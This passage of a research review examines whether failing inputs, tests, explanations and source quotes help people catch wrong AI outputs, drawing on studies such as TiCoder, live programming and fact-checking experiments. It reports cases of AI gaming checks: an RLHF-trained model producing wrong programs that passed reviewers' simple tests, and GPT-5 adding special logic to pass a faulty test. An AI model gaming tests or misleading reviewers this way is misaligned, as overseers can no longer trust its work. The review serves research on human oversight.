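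Reviewers whose labels described a kind of problem, such as "bad prediction" or "battlefield counting issues", tended to find more bugs (correlations of 0.45 to 0.54). Labels that gave only a location or a number weren't associated with better results. Naming a kind of problem may help people recognise the next instance, or better reviewers may write better labels. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking only half the reviewers to name the kind of problem.

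### How many examples, and which ones?

None of these studies varied the number of failures people saw and then measured how well they judged a fault's extent. The best available guide to how many cases to show is reasoning about which ones rule out wrong descriptions, together with limited evidence that cases from both sides of a boundary help. For the underscore function, four well-chosen inputs are enough to tell the descriptions below apart.

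| Input | Result | Description it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "a_b_c" | Wrongly accepted | The function works on every string |
| "aa_bb_cc" | Wrongly accepted | It fails only when the words are single letters |
| "a_b_c_d" | Wrongly accepted | It fails only on exactly three words |
| "a__b" | Correctly rejected | It fails on every string with more than one underscore |

Only the true description of the fault, three or more words joined by single underscores, fits all four examples. Ten more three-word strings would have added almost nothing. The examples that fail should differ from one another as much as possible, and the examples that work should be as close as possible to ones that fail.

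An overseer of a real system doesn't know the true description in advance, so they have to sample to find varied failures. Suppose 70% of a system's failures are of an obvious kind and 30% are of a subtler kind with the same cause. Five failures picked at random will all be of the obvious kind 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten will be 3% of the time. Shrinking each failure to a minimal case can remove this variety. If a tool removes characters from "aa_bb_cc_dd" for as long as the function keeps failing, it ends up with three single letters again and loses the evidence about four words. A sensible compromise is to show the minimal case first, with a few of the original failures beside it.

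Near-misses should, where possible, test the overseer's own description of the fault. If an overseer thinks a chatbot gives bad advice about fixed-term tenancies, they need to see fixed-term questions it answered well and questions about other tenancies it answered badly.

Letting people try their own inputs may work better than showing them any fixed set of examples. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people thought aloud as they worked out the rules of unfamiliar computer games. Across 144 attempts, the researchers recorded 15 false conclusions that players had accepted, and saw players correct 11 of them as they kept playing. One player believed a shape had to enter another before its length could change, then found that clicking on its end was enough. A game shows the effect of every move immediately, but an overseer gets feedback that clear only when they can tell whether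 each new output is right.

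## Do tests help people judge code written by AI?

Anyone can run a small program on a new input within seconds, so AI-written code should be one of the areas where failing inputs can most easily help an overseer. Two small experiments suggest that tests and visible results help programmers judge such code. A third shows how many wrong programs can pass the tests that reviewers write themselves. None of these experiments assigned reviewers at random to see a failing test, a summary or an explanation, so they can't show which works best.

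### Judging two tests before seeing the code

Fakhoury and colleagues built TiCoder, a tool that shows a programmer tests before it shows any code. The programmer describes a function in English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder then shows the programmer one test, for instance that the function should return True for "aa_bb_cc". If the programmer marks the test as wrong, TiCoder deletes every candidate that returns True for that string.

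The 15 participants were professional developers, researchers and PhD students. Each did three short Python tasks, including the underscore task, using a different version of the assistant for each one. Every task had four faulty candidate programs from GPT-3.5 and a correct one from a public benchmark. Participants had up to 15 minutes to decide which candidate, if any, was correct. They could run the code but not edit it.

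| Version of the assistant | Candidates left after correct answers | Correct decisions | Average time | Self-reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 5 | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Participant marks two tests as right or wrong | 3 or 4 | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Participant supplies the output for two tests | 3 or 4 | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Marking tests as right or wrong significantly improved decisions (p = 0.001), but supplying the outputs did not. Both versions with tests significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time could easily be due to chance.

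These percentages are based on very few decisions. They match 6 correct out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17, although the design called for 15 decisions with each version. A simple comparison of 6 out of 15 with 11 out of 13 gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it ignores that the same people used every version. So the benefit of marking tests is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

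Participants without tests often failed because they didn't try the right inputs. On the underscore task, three of them chose a wrong program. One had run nothing, and the other two had written their own tests, but none exposed the fault. On another task, two participants tested only the candidates they already thought were promising.

Supplying an output is harder than judging one. As described earlier, half of the participants who had to supply the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 gave the wrong one. In TiCoder, such a mistake does more damage than overlooking a bug, because the tool deletes the correct program when its output differs from the participant's answer. After that, the participant can only be right by rejecting all the remaining programs. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that people can skip a test.

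A proposed answer makes the job easier, but it can also mislead. Every participant accepted the right answer, 0, when the tool proposed it, but some might also have accepted 3. Everyone who had to mark a generated test with an easier mistake rejected it. That test expected True for "Hello_world", which has a capital letter.

### Choosing which test to show

A programmer will only answer a few questions, so TiCoder looks for tests that divide the candidates as evenly as possible. It runs every test on every candidate and gives each test a score:

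score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

Suppose exactly one of ten candidates is correct, and each is equally likely to be. A test that five pass and five fail scores 5/5 = 1, and five candidates remain whatever the programmer answers. A test that nine pass and one fails scores 1/9, or about 0.11. It leaves nine candidates nine times out of ten and one otherwise, an average of 8.2. A test that all ten pass scores 0 and eliminates no candidates.

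An even split means the candidates disagree, but the programmer may not know which is right. One benchmark problem concerned the zeros in a list of numbers, and the test with the highest score used an empty list. Eight candidates passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The formula ignores crashes, so the score was 8/11, or 0.73. But the problem didn't define an answer for an empty list, so nobody could have marked the test right or wrong, and the tool could not have deleted any candidates. The method also can't expose a mistake that all the candidates share, because they will all give the same wrong output.

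The researchers fixed the tests for the human experiment in advance and made sure that each caught one or two of the five candidates. They tried out the formula in a simulation on 427 short Python problems, with a correct reference program answering the questions instead of a person. GPT-4's top suggestion was right for 67% of the problems before any questions were asked, 82% after one question and 84% after five. Real programmers would gain less because, unlike the reference program, they can misread a task.

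### A shorter list or a clearer task?

Participants who judged tests also had fewer programs to choose from, which makes even a blind guess more likely to be right. A simple model gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose participants recognise the correct program with probability k and otherwise guess among the five. Then:

k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.40, so k = 0.25

With four candidates, the same people would be right 0.25 + 0.75/4 = 44% of the time, and with three, 50% of the time. Participants who marked tests were right 84% of the time (11 out of 13), so the shorter list probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But a 95% interval for that result goes down to about 55%. The model also assumes that the deleted programs were no more convincing than the others. If the tests removed the most convincing wrong programs, the shorter list would explain more of the gain.

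The tests may also have helped people understand the task. One task asked for the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and participants without tests struggled to phrase their questions about it. One managed only by making up an example, the list 1, 2, 4, 1. Participants with tests could point to the examples on the screen.

Tests helped GPT-4 in a similar way. When the researchers added the benchmark's own tests to its instructions, its accuracy on the Python problems rose from 67% to 81% with no human involved. A test can therefore help as a more exact description of what the user wants, even if it never exposes a fault.

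A test is a counterexample only to the programs that fail it. TiCoder's users never see those failures, because the tool compares the outputs and deletes the programs that fail. The experiment is therefore good evidence that programmers can judge short examples and that software can use their judgments. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would recognise a wrong output from a program they were reviewing. A follow-up could delete the same programs for one group without showing any tests, and show another group the tests without deleting anything.

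### Watching the values as a program runs

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to ordinary review in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*. In live programming, an editor shows the values a program computes beside each line and updates them whenever the code changes. Of the 17 participants, most of them students, eight had this display. The other nine could run the code and print values themselves.

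For each of two tasks, participants had ten minutes and could choose from five AI suggestions. In the first task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a piece of DNA, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. All five suggestions were wrong, some only in how they handled ties. In the second, the program had to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

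All the failures to judge the code occurred in the group without the display. Three people accepted a wrong program in the DNA task, and three ran out of time in the dog task before deciding. For each task, that is three out of nine compared with none out of eight, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had the display. That difference has a p-value of about 0.03, but it combines two different kinds of failure, and the researchers didn't plan the comparison.

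The DNA task is more informative because everyone started with an input that contained a tie. The almost-correct suggestions returned the wrong pair for it, so participants already had a failing input and only had to recognise the failure. Of the three who missed it, one never ran the code. The other two ran a suggestion, saw a plausible pair of letters and accepted it. Five of the eight people with the display noticed the problem because they could see two pairs with the same count. In terms of f × r, the display seems to have raised r, the chance of recognising a failure, by showing the steps behind an output that was hard to check by itself.

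One of the people who accepted a faulty program was also influenced by a false description of it. They said that the program's comments were a key reason for choosing it. According to the first comment, the program resolved ties alphabetically, but it didn't.

The results also fit Vasconcelos's argument that people check more when checking takes little effort. In the dog task, participants with the display spent 14% of their time in the panel of suggestions, compared with 30% for those without it (p = 0.02), and reported less effort and frustration. In the DNA task, the display did not significantly change reading time or reduce mental load. Ferdowsi and colleagues think this is because people with the display found the bug and then had to fix it, which was hard.

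Both experiments used single functions written by AI models that are now several generations old. Current models would get most such tasks right. Reviewers today are more likely to face an occasional fault in a large change, where the values of every line won't fit on a screen and an input that exposes the fault is harder to find.

### When all of the reviewer's tests pass

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reviewers who had to find failing inputs themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually using automated ratings in place of human ones. Ten engineering and computing students judged a small model's solutions to programming problems, some written before this training and some after. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their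 own tests.

In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The researchers therefore used simple tests as their substitute for human approval. During training, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that reviewers accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
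| Judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The first row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of programs that reviewers approved rose by 14 percentage points after the training, although the model solved hardly any more problems. Reviewers took slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being careless.

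Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the reviewer's first test. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests the reviewer wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. But it passed every test its reviewer tried, while the earlier program typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so reviewers depended more on their tests.

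The training had in effect selected for programs with faults that simple tests miss. This lowers f, the chance that a search finds a failing input, and a reviewer who sees every test pass can't tell that f has fallen. The experiment had no group without tests, so it can't show whether writing tests helped. It also doesn't show what reviewers would have done with a failing input that someone else found.

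Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiments. The training cut off the end of the text in about a third of the programming problems and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, or pieces of words. This limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read.

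Wen's study also included a reading task, where the flaw was much worse. According to Chandna and colleagues, the training had shortened the stories so much that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards without giving better answers. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the experiment with human reviewers.

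The criticism therefore weakens the claim about what normal training does to a model, but not the finding about the reviewers. They accepted almost half of the wrong programs in that sample, even though they had ten minutes and could run any test they liked.

Much newer models can also write code to fit a test instead of the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes GPT-5 adding special logic to pass a test whose expected output was wrong. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence if the model could see the test while writing the code.

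### Can AI find the failing inputs?

If reviewers' own tests are too simple, a language model could look for better ones. Models have become much better at this. As described earlier, the best success rate at finding tests that wrong contest programs fail was below 10% in early 2025. It was 65% in the 2026 experiments with CodeHacker, which used a different set of programs. But most code that overseers review lacks the precise specifications that contest problems have.

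Models have improved since then. In the 2026 experiments with CodeHacker, described earlier, the best model found failing inputs for 65% of wrong contest programs. The two figures come from different sets of programs, so comparing them doesn't measure the progress exactly. Contest problems also have precise specifications, unlike most code that overseers review.

Letting a model run code can remove one kind of false alarm, in which the input it submits is invalid. When two DeepSeek models had to write a failing input without running anything, 45 of one model's attempts and 36 of the other's failed the validity checks. When the models could run code and resubmit after an error, no attempts failed those checks. But this doesn't make the model much better at finding the fault.

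More attempts at finding a counterexample also help if a machine can discard the bad ones. In *Learning to Disprove*, which concerns mathematical claims, GPT-4.1-mini solved 19 of 1,058 counterexample problems with one attempt each and 103 with nine. Lean, a proof checker, rejects the wrong attempts, so the extra ones take none of the overseer's time. With ordinary code and no reference solution, someone would have to judge each attempt.

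Crashes are an exception, because people can recognise a crash as a failure without knowing the right output. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes and similar errors. *Following Dragons* (Luu, Pasdar and colleagues, 2026) used programmers' review comments to direct a fuzzer towards risky code. A language model picks out comments that raise possible security concerns, finds the code they refer to, and adds markers that tell the fuzzer which values to explore.

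This approach uncovered more than 40 unknown bugs in the programming language PHP, which other fuzzers had been testing for years. In one case, setting the size of a block of memory to the malformed value "9690x-D" got past PHP's checks and caused a crash. For bugs like this one, r is close to 1. But a program that charges the wrong price will usually keep running, so a fuzzer that only looks for crashes will miss the mistake.

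### Tests designed to fail

Meta has tried to find the other kind of bug in its own software. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for a code change before the change goes live, looking for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Each such test shows that the change altered the program's behaviour, and an engineer then has to decide whether this was a mistake.

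The more successful of the two methods they developed works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the change and its description, and infers what the programmer was trying to do.
2. It lists ways in which that attempt could go wrong.
3. For each one, it writes a deliberately faulty version of the old code, and then a test that the old code passes and the faulty version fails.
4. The system runs these tests on the programmer's actual change and keeps those that fail.

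The simpler method skips the first two steps and treats the change itself as the faulty version.

| Method | Tests written | Passed on the old code and failed on the new | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the aim and likely mistakes | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |
| Treat the change as faulty | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |

Most of these failing tests were false alarms. Many depended on details that a programmer may freely change, such as how often one function calls another or the order in which a program stores its data. Some contained faulty mocks, which are simple stand-ins for other parts of the system. In other cases, the software that runs the tests failed.

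A correct repair can also cause a false alarm. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, an earlier paper from Meta, lists this as one possible outcome. Suppose the old underscore function wrongly accepts "aa_bb_cc", and a tool writes a test that passes only if the function accepts that string. When a programmer fixes the function, the test fails, and the repair looks like a new bug.

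Becker and colleagues used fixed rules and several language models to screen out false alarms, and people reviewed the rest. The models cut the reviewers' work by about 70%. They were right about more than 98% of the cases they marked as false alarms, but this figure means little because almost all the failing tests were false alarms.

The team contacted engineers about 41 suspicious changes in behaviour. The engineers confirmed eight (19.5%) as real problems, four of which would have caused serious failures. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 34%. The 41 cases were also the most promising ones, so the share of real faults among all the failing tests must be much lower.

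A false-alarm rate of about 80% can still be acceptable if each alarm takes little time, and engineers could dismiss a false one within a few minutes. If each of the 33 false alarms took five minutes, the engineers spent less than three hours on them in total, or about 20 minutes for every real problem. This estimate excludes the time people spent screening hundreds of failing tests beforehand.

The alarms were quick to dismiss partly because engineers first received a short chat message, not a failing test. The message described what had changed and asked whether they had intended it. For example, it might ask whether an expression that used to be true should now be false. Engineers looked at the test code only if the change surprised them. The team found that people could answer such a question much faster than they could make sense of a test. This is one company's experience, and Becker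 and colleagues didn't compare the two formats in a trial. But it suggests that a failing input may work best when people first see a one-sentence summary of the behaviour it reveals.

The engineers at Meta were asked about their own changes, so they usually knew what they had meant to do. Many overseers of AI lack this advantage. Someone reviewing a change that an AI system wrote knows only what they asked for, and the request may not mention the behaviour in question. They could easily dismiss a real fault as intended, and a count of confirmed problems would not include it.

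## Do explanations help people catch wrong AI answers, and do examples or evidence do better?

Explanations often make people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether it is right or wrong. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that, in earlier experiments, explanations could make people's decisions more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects can cancel out. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) cites a review that searched hundreds of studies and found only nine that met its criteria. In those nine, adding an explanation to the AI's answer had no significant effect on how well people classified things.

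Explanations can also lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used prohibited information, such as race and gender, to make bail decisions. Among 41 participants, those who saw a misleading explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than those who saw none, although its decisions were the same.

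People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In an experiment by Pafla and colleagues, 136 people answered questions about short texts with help from an AI that was right half the time. Some saw highlighted words or a written explanation, and others saw neither. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who trusted the AI more and liked the explanations more tended to score lower. The group that saw the lowest-rated explanations had the highest average score. Distrust is useful when an AI is wrong half the time, so trusting the AI and liking its explanations would probably be less strongly linked to low scores if the system were more accurate.

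### Making the check cheaper than the task

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer much easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of a maze's four exits was the true one, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. In most of the experiments, the suggestion was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the mistake.

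In mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the path did not noticeably change how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted wrong answers less often when the path was highlighted. Checking a path takes only slightly less effort than solving a small maze, but far less than solving a large one.

The researchers also varied how hard the path was to check in the large mazes.

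| What people saw with the AI's answer | People | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85 | The baseline |
| The path in words ("left, left, up, right") | 85 | No clear difference |
| The path highlighted on the maze | 85 | Lower |
| A highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall | 16 | Lower |
| A highlighted path that turned blue after crossing a wall | 15 | 0% |

The written path contained the same information as the path highlighted in blue, but people had to trace it through the maze one step at a time. With the blue path, they had almost nothing left to check. Of the aids in these studies, the blue path is the closest to a counterexample because it marks the exact step where the AI's answer breaks a rule.

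The 0% comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong answers. Even if nobody in such a small group makes a mistake, up to about 18% of people in general might accept at least one wrong answer. The researchers also recruited this group after the larger ones, so they didn't randomly assign people to it. The result is easier to achieve in a maze than in most work that needs oversight. Everyone knows that a path can't cross a wall, and software can mark where one does, but no program can reliably mark the first bad step in a legal opinion.

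In another of the experiments, people also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This supports the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Results from crowd workers with little at stake may therefore overstate how often a doctor or an engineer would accept a wrong answer.

A designer can also get people to think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But people also accepted fewer correct answers, and they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

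### Similar cases against highlighted features

Two common kinds of explanation are highlighted features and similar cases. Highlighted features show which parts of the input counted most towards the AI's answer, such as words in a text or areas of a photo. Similar cases are examples from the AI's training data that resemble the one in question. They are more concrete than highlighted features, but software selects them for their resemblance, whether or not the AI got them wrong. Experiments with similar cases are therefore only indirect evidence of how well counterexamples work.

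Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared highlighted features with similar cases as explanations for an AI's answers. Most of the 26 participants had a graduate degree and experience with machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's answer. Half the cases came with highlighted features, and the other half came with two similar cases, each showing both the AI's answer and the correct one. The researchers chose the 16 cases so that the AI was right on ten of them, or 62.5%.

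| Task | Alone | With highlighted features | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People did better with similar cases than they had alone, and better than the AI, which scored 62.5%. With highlighted features, they did about as well as the AI or as they had alone.

| AI's answer | Right decisions alone | With highlighted features | With similar cases |
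|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 183 of 260 (70%) | 114 of 130 (88%) | 114 of 130 (88%) |
| Wrong | 69 of 156 (44%) | 16 of 78 (21%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |

When the AI was right, people improved equally with both kinds of explanation. When it was wrong, people shown highlighted features got less than half as many cases right as they had alone, while people shown similar cases did as well as before. A simple test comparing 16 of 78 correct with 34 of 78 gives a p-value of about 0.002, but it doesn't account for each person making several of these decisions. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as exploratory.

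In some of the similar cases, the AI happened to have been wrong, and these cases seem to account for much of the difference. The counts below cover only the 78 decisions in which people saw similar cases and the AI was wrong.

| AI's record on the two similar cases | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Wrong on one | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Right on both | 9 of 33 (27%) |

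When people saw that the AI was wrong on both similar cases, nearly all of them overruled its answer to the current case. Seeing it fail on only one made no measurable difference. This is some of the best evidence in this literature that seeing an AI fail helps people reject its next mistake, but it has two weaknesses. In this sample, whenever the AI was wrong on both similar cases, it was also wrong on the current one, which wouldn't always be true in ordinary use. People may also have copied the correct answers from the similar cases, although copying wouldn't explain their overall accuracy of 71%, because always copying the nearest case would have given only 60% to 63%.

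The participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest why the highlighted features did harm. The colours drew their attention away from the text, and one participant said the highlights encouraged them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. People with a weak hunch often deferred to the AI if they couldn't find anything wrong with the highlights.

### When similar cases mislead

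A larger experiment found that similar cases can also make people give up correct answers. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photos, using reference pictures of each species. People answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photos. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the suggestion alone, with parts of the photo highlighted, with two similar photos from the training data, or with similar photos that also had highlights.

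| Help with the AI's suggestion | Switched to the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photos | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar photos, with or without highlights, accepted correct advice significantly more often than people who saw only highlights. But they kept their own correct answers significantly less often than people who got no explanation. None of the explanations improved final accuracy over the suggestion alone. Casolin and colleagues warn that good examples can mislead people into accepting bad advice.

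One difference between the experiments could explain the conflict. Chen's participants saw the AI's answer and the correct answer for each similar case, so they could see when the AI had failed. Casolin's team left out both answers because highlighted features don't contain that information. Suppose an AI mistakes one species of gull for another and supports its answer with two photos of the wrong species. The photos make the wrong answer more convincing because all three birds look alike, which is also why the AI made the mistake.

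Other studies disagree about which kind is better. According to Casolin and colleagues, Wang and Yin found that highlighted features helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while similar cases didn't. In a study of image classification, Humer and others found that similar cases helped people spot wrong advice, while highlights had no significant effect. In a clinical setting, Du and others found no significant difference in how often people accepted recommendations. In another bird experiment, Morrison and others found that examples matching the AI's wrong answer were more likely to mislead experts than non-experts. These studies used different tasks and chose their examples in different ways, so "examples" is too broad a category to judge as a whole.

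### Highlights and systematic flaws

The studies above asked people to judge one answer at a time. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) also asked people what was generally wrong with a model. Their participants, who knew machine learning, compared two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One, trained on mislabelled photos, detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Some participants saw heat maps of the areas that mattered most to each model. Others saw ideal heat maps that the researchers had designed to reveal the answer.

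None of the heat maps significantly improved how often people chose the better model for a given photo. People who saw one common type chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 68% for people without heat maps. But the ideal heat map may have helped people describe the flaw. About 42% of those who saw it mentioned that one model responded to other vehicles, compared with 17% of those without heat maps. These percentages match 5 of 12 people and 1 of 6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

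In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of a photo would change a model's answer. The simplest pattern was that blurring didn't turn a "no" into a "yes". Among people without heat maps, 83% noticed this, compared with 12.5% of those with ordinary heat maps. If the groups had 6 and 24 people, which would fit the percentages, the p-value is about 0.002. Im and colleagues suggest that people with heat maps on every photo concentrated on reading each map and missed the pattern across photos.

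### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the AI's decision, can conflict with explanations that highlight features. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, 2020) shows that a feature with a large weight may make no difference to the decision.

An invented clinical model illustrates this. It flags a patient as high-risk if their score is at least 50. A particular patient scores 90:

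10 (starting score) + 30 (age) + 25 (blood pressure) + 25 (infection marker) = 90

Age has the largest weight, but without its 30 points the score would still be 60, and the model would still flag the patient. Without the points for both age and blood pressure, the score would fall to 35, and the model would no longer flag the patient. Age and blood pressure together are therefore a counterfactual explanation that, like a minimal counterexample, contains nothing unnecessary.

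A counterfactual doesn't show whether a decision is right, but it can reveal a fault in how the model reached it. Suppose a model reports pneumonia but would have reported healthy lungs if the same image had carried another scanner's label. A doctor who knows that the label can't affect the patient's lungs can tell that the model used an irrelevant clue, though the diagnosis could still be correct.

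Experiments have found clearer evidence that people like counterfactual explanations than that these explanations improve their decisions. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people trusted counterfactual explanations more than causal ones, which state why the system decided as it did, and were more satisfied with them. Counterfactual explanations also helped people work out which features affected the system's decisions. But the paper cites several studies in which they did not improve people's performance on the task.

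### Explanations against source passages

Fact-checking allows a more direct comparison between an AI's explanation and the evidence behind it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 crowd workers into five groups of 16 and had each person judge the truth of 20 claims, half of them false. Other crowd workers had written the claims to fool people, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search tool. Another saw a paragraph by ChatGPT giving its verdict and reasons, based on the same passages.

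| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The passages and the explanation raised overall accuracy by about the same amount, and people took less than half as long with the explanation. But when ChatGPT was wrong, 65% of the judgments people made with its explanation followed it, which is worse than guessing. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed that anything was wrong. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so accepting every verdict would have been slightly more accurate than the 74% people achieved by reading its explanations.

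Which aid is better overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share a of the claims, and the accuracy figures in the table stay the same, the two aids are equally good when:

87a + 35(1 − a) = 79a + 54(1 − a), so a ≈ 0.70

For any AI that is right more than about 70% of the time, explanations would lead to more correct decisions than passages would, but they would still be worse for catching errors. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 claims. People with explanations would judge about 844 claims correctly, compared with about 778 for people with passages. But they would accept about 33 of the AI's 50 mistakes, while people with passages would misjudge about 23 of those claims.

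People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT was given the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called this false, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers can spot that contradiction without a source, but a wrong explanation that is consistent gives them no such clue.

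Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly solve the problem. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people were 43% accurate with both and 35% accurate with the explanation alone, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.15). People were also less accurate when the passages lacked necessary sentences, and the search tool found all the necessary sentences for only 81.5% of the claims.

### Showing both sides

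The fifth group in the same experiment saw two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. When ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was wrong, this group was right 56% of the time, significantly more often than the group that saw the one-sided explanation (35%). When the ordinary verdict was right, this group was right 73% of the time, significantly less often than the one-sided group (87%). Neither result differed significantly from that of the group that saw passages.

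Two-sided explanations reduce over-reliance partly because people no longer see a single recommended answer. They have to judge which side is more convincing, and ChatGPT could write a convincing argument for the wrong one. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The explanation in favour repeated that he ranked third, and the one against put him fifth, which was correct. Without a source, a reader can't tell which rank is right. In about a quarter of their comments on these explanations, people said they had relied on both sides giving the same answer, which happened when ChatGPT failed to argue for its assigned side.

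### Leaving out the AI's verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an AI's fact-check help people and which mislead them. They used sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict.

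The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average person without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers focused on these 280 sentences. They divided people into ten groups of about 72 and showed the groups different parts of the fact-check.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
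|---|---|---|
| The sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

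Selected quotes were the only aid that helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right, but did enough harm when they were wrong to cancel out the gain. The AI's search results alone made no difference, perhaps because people still had to find the relevant sentence themselves. Showing people two opposing fact-checks prevented over-reliance on the AI but also removed the benefit of its help.

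The evidence for quotes is weaker than the table suggests. Overall accuracy rose from 69.3% without help to 73.3% with quotes (p = 0.023), but the team compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them worked, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 19%. The baseline figures are also slightly inconsistent. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so baseline accuracies of 71.3% when it was right and 61.5% when it was wrong would average about 67%, not 69.3%. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain.

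The benefit also disappeared as people became more experienced. In a later round with the same pool of workers, people without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the low-confidence sentences, quotes no longer improved accuracy (p = 0.65), and the full fact-check with its verdict and confidence significantly reduced it (p = 0.004). An aid that helps beginners may therefore not help experienced overseers, and may even make them less accurate.

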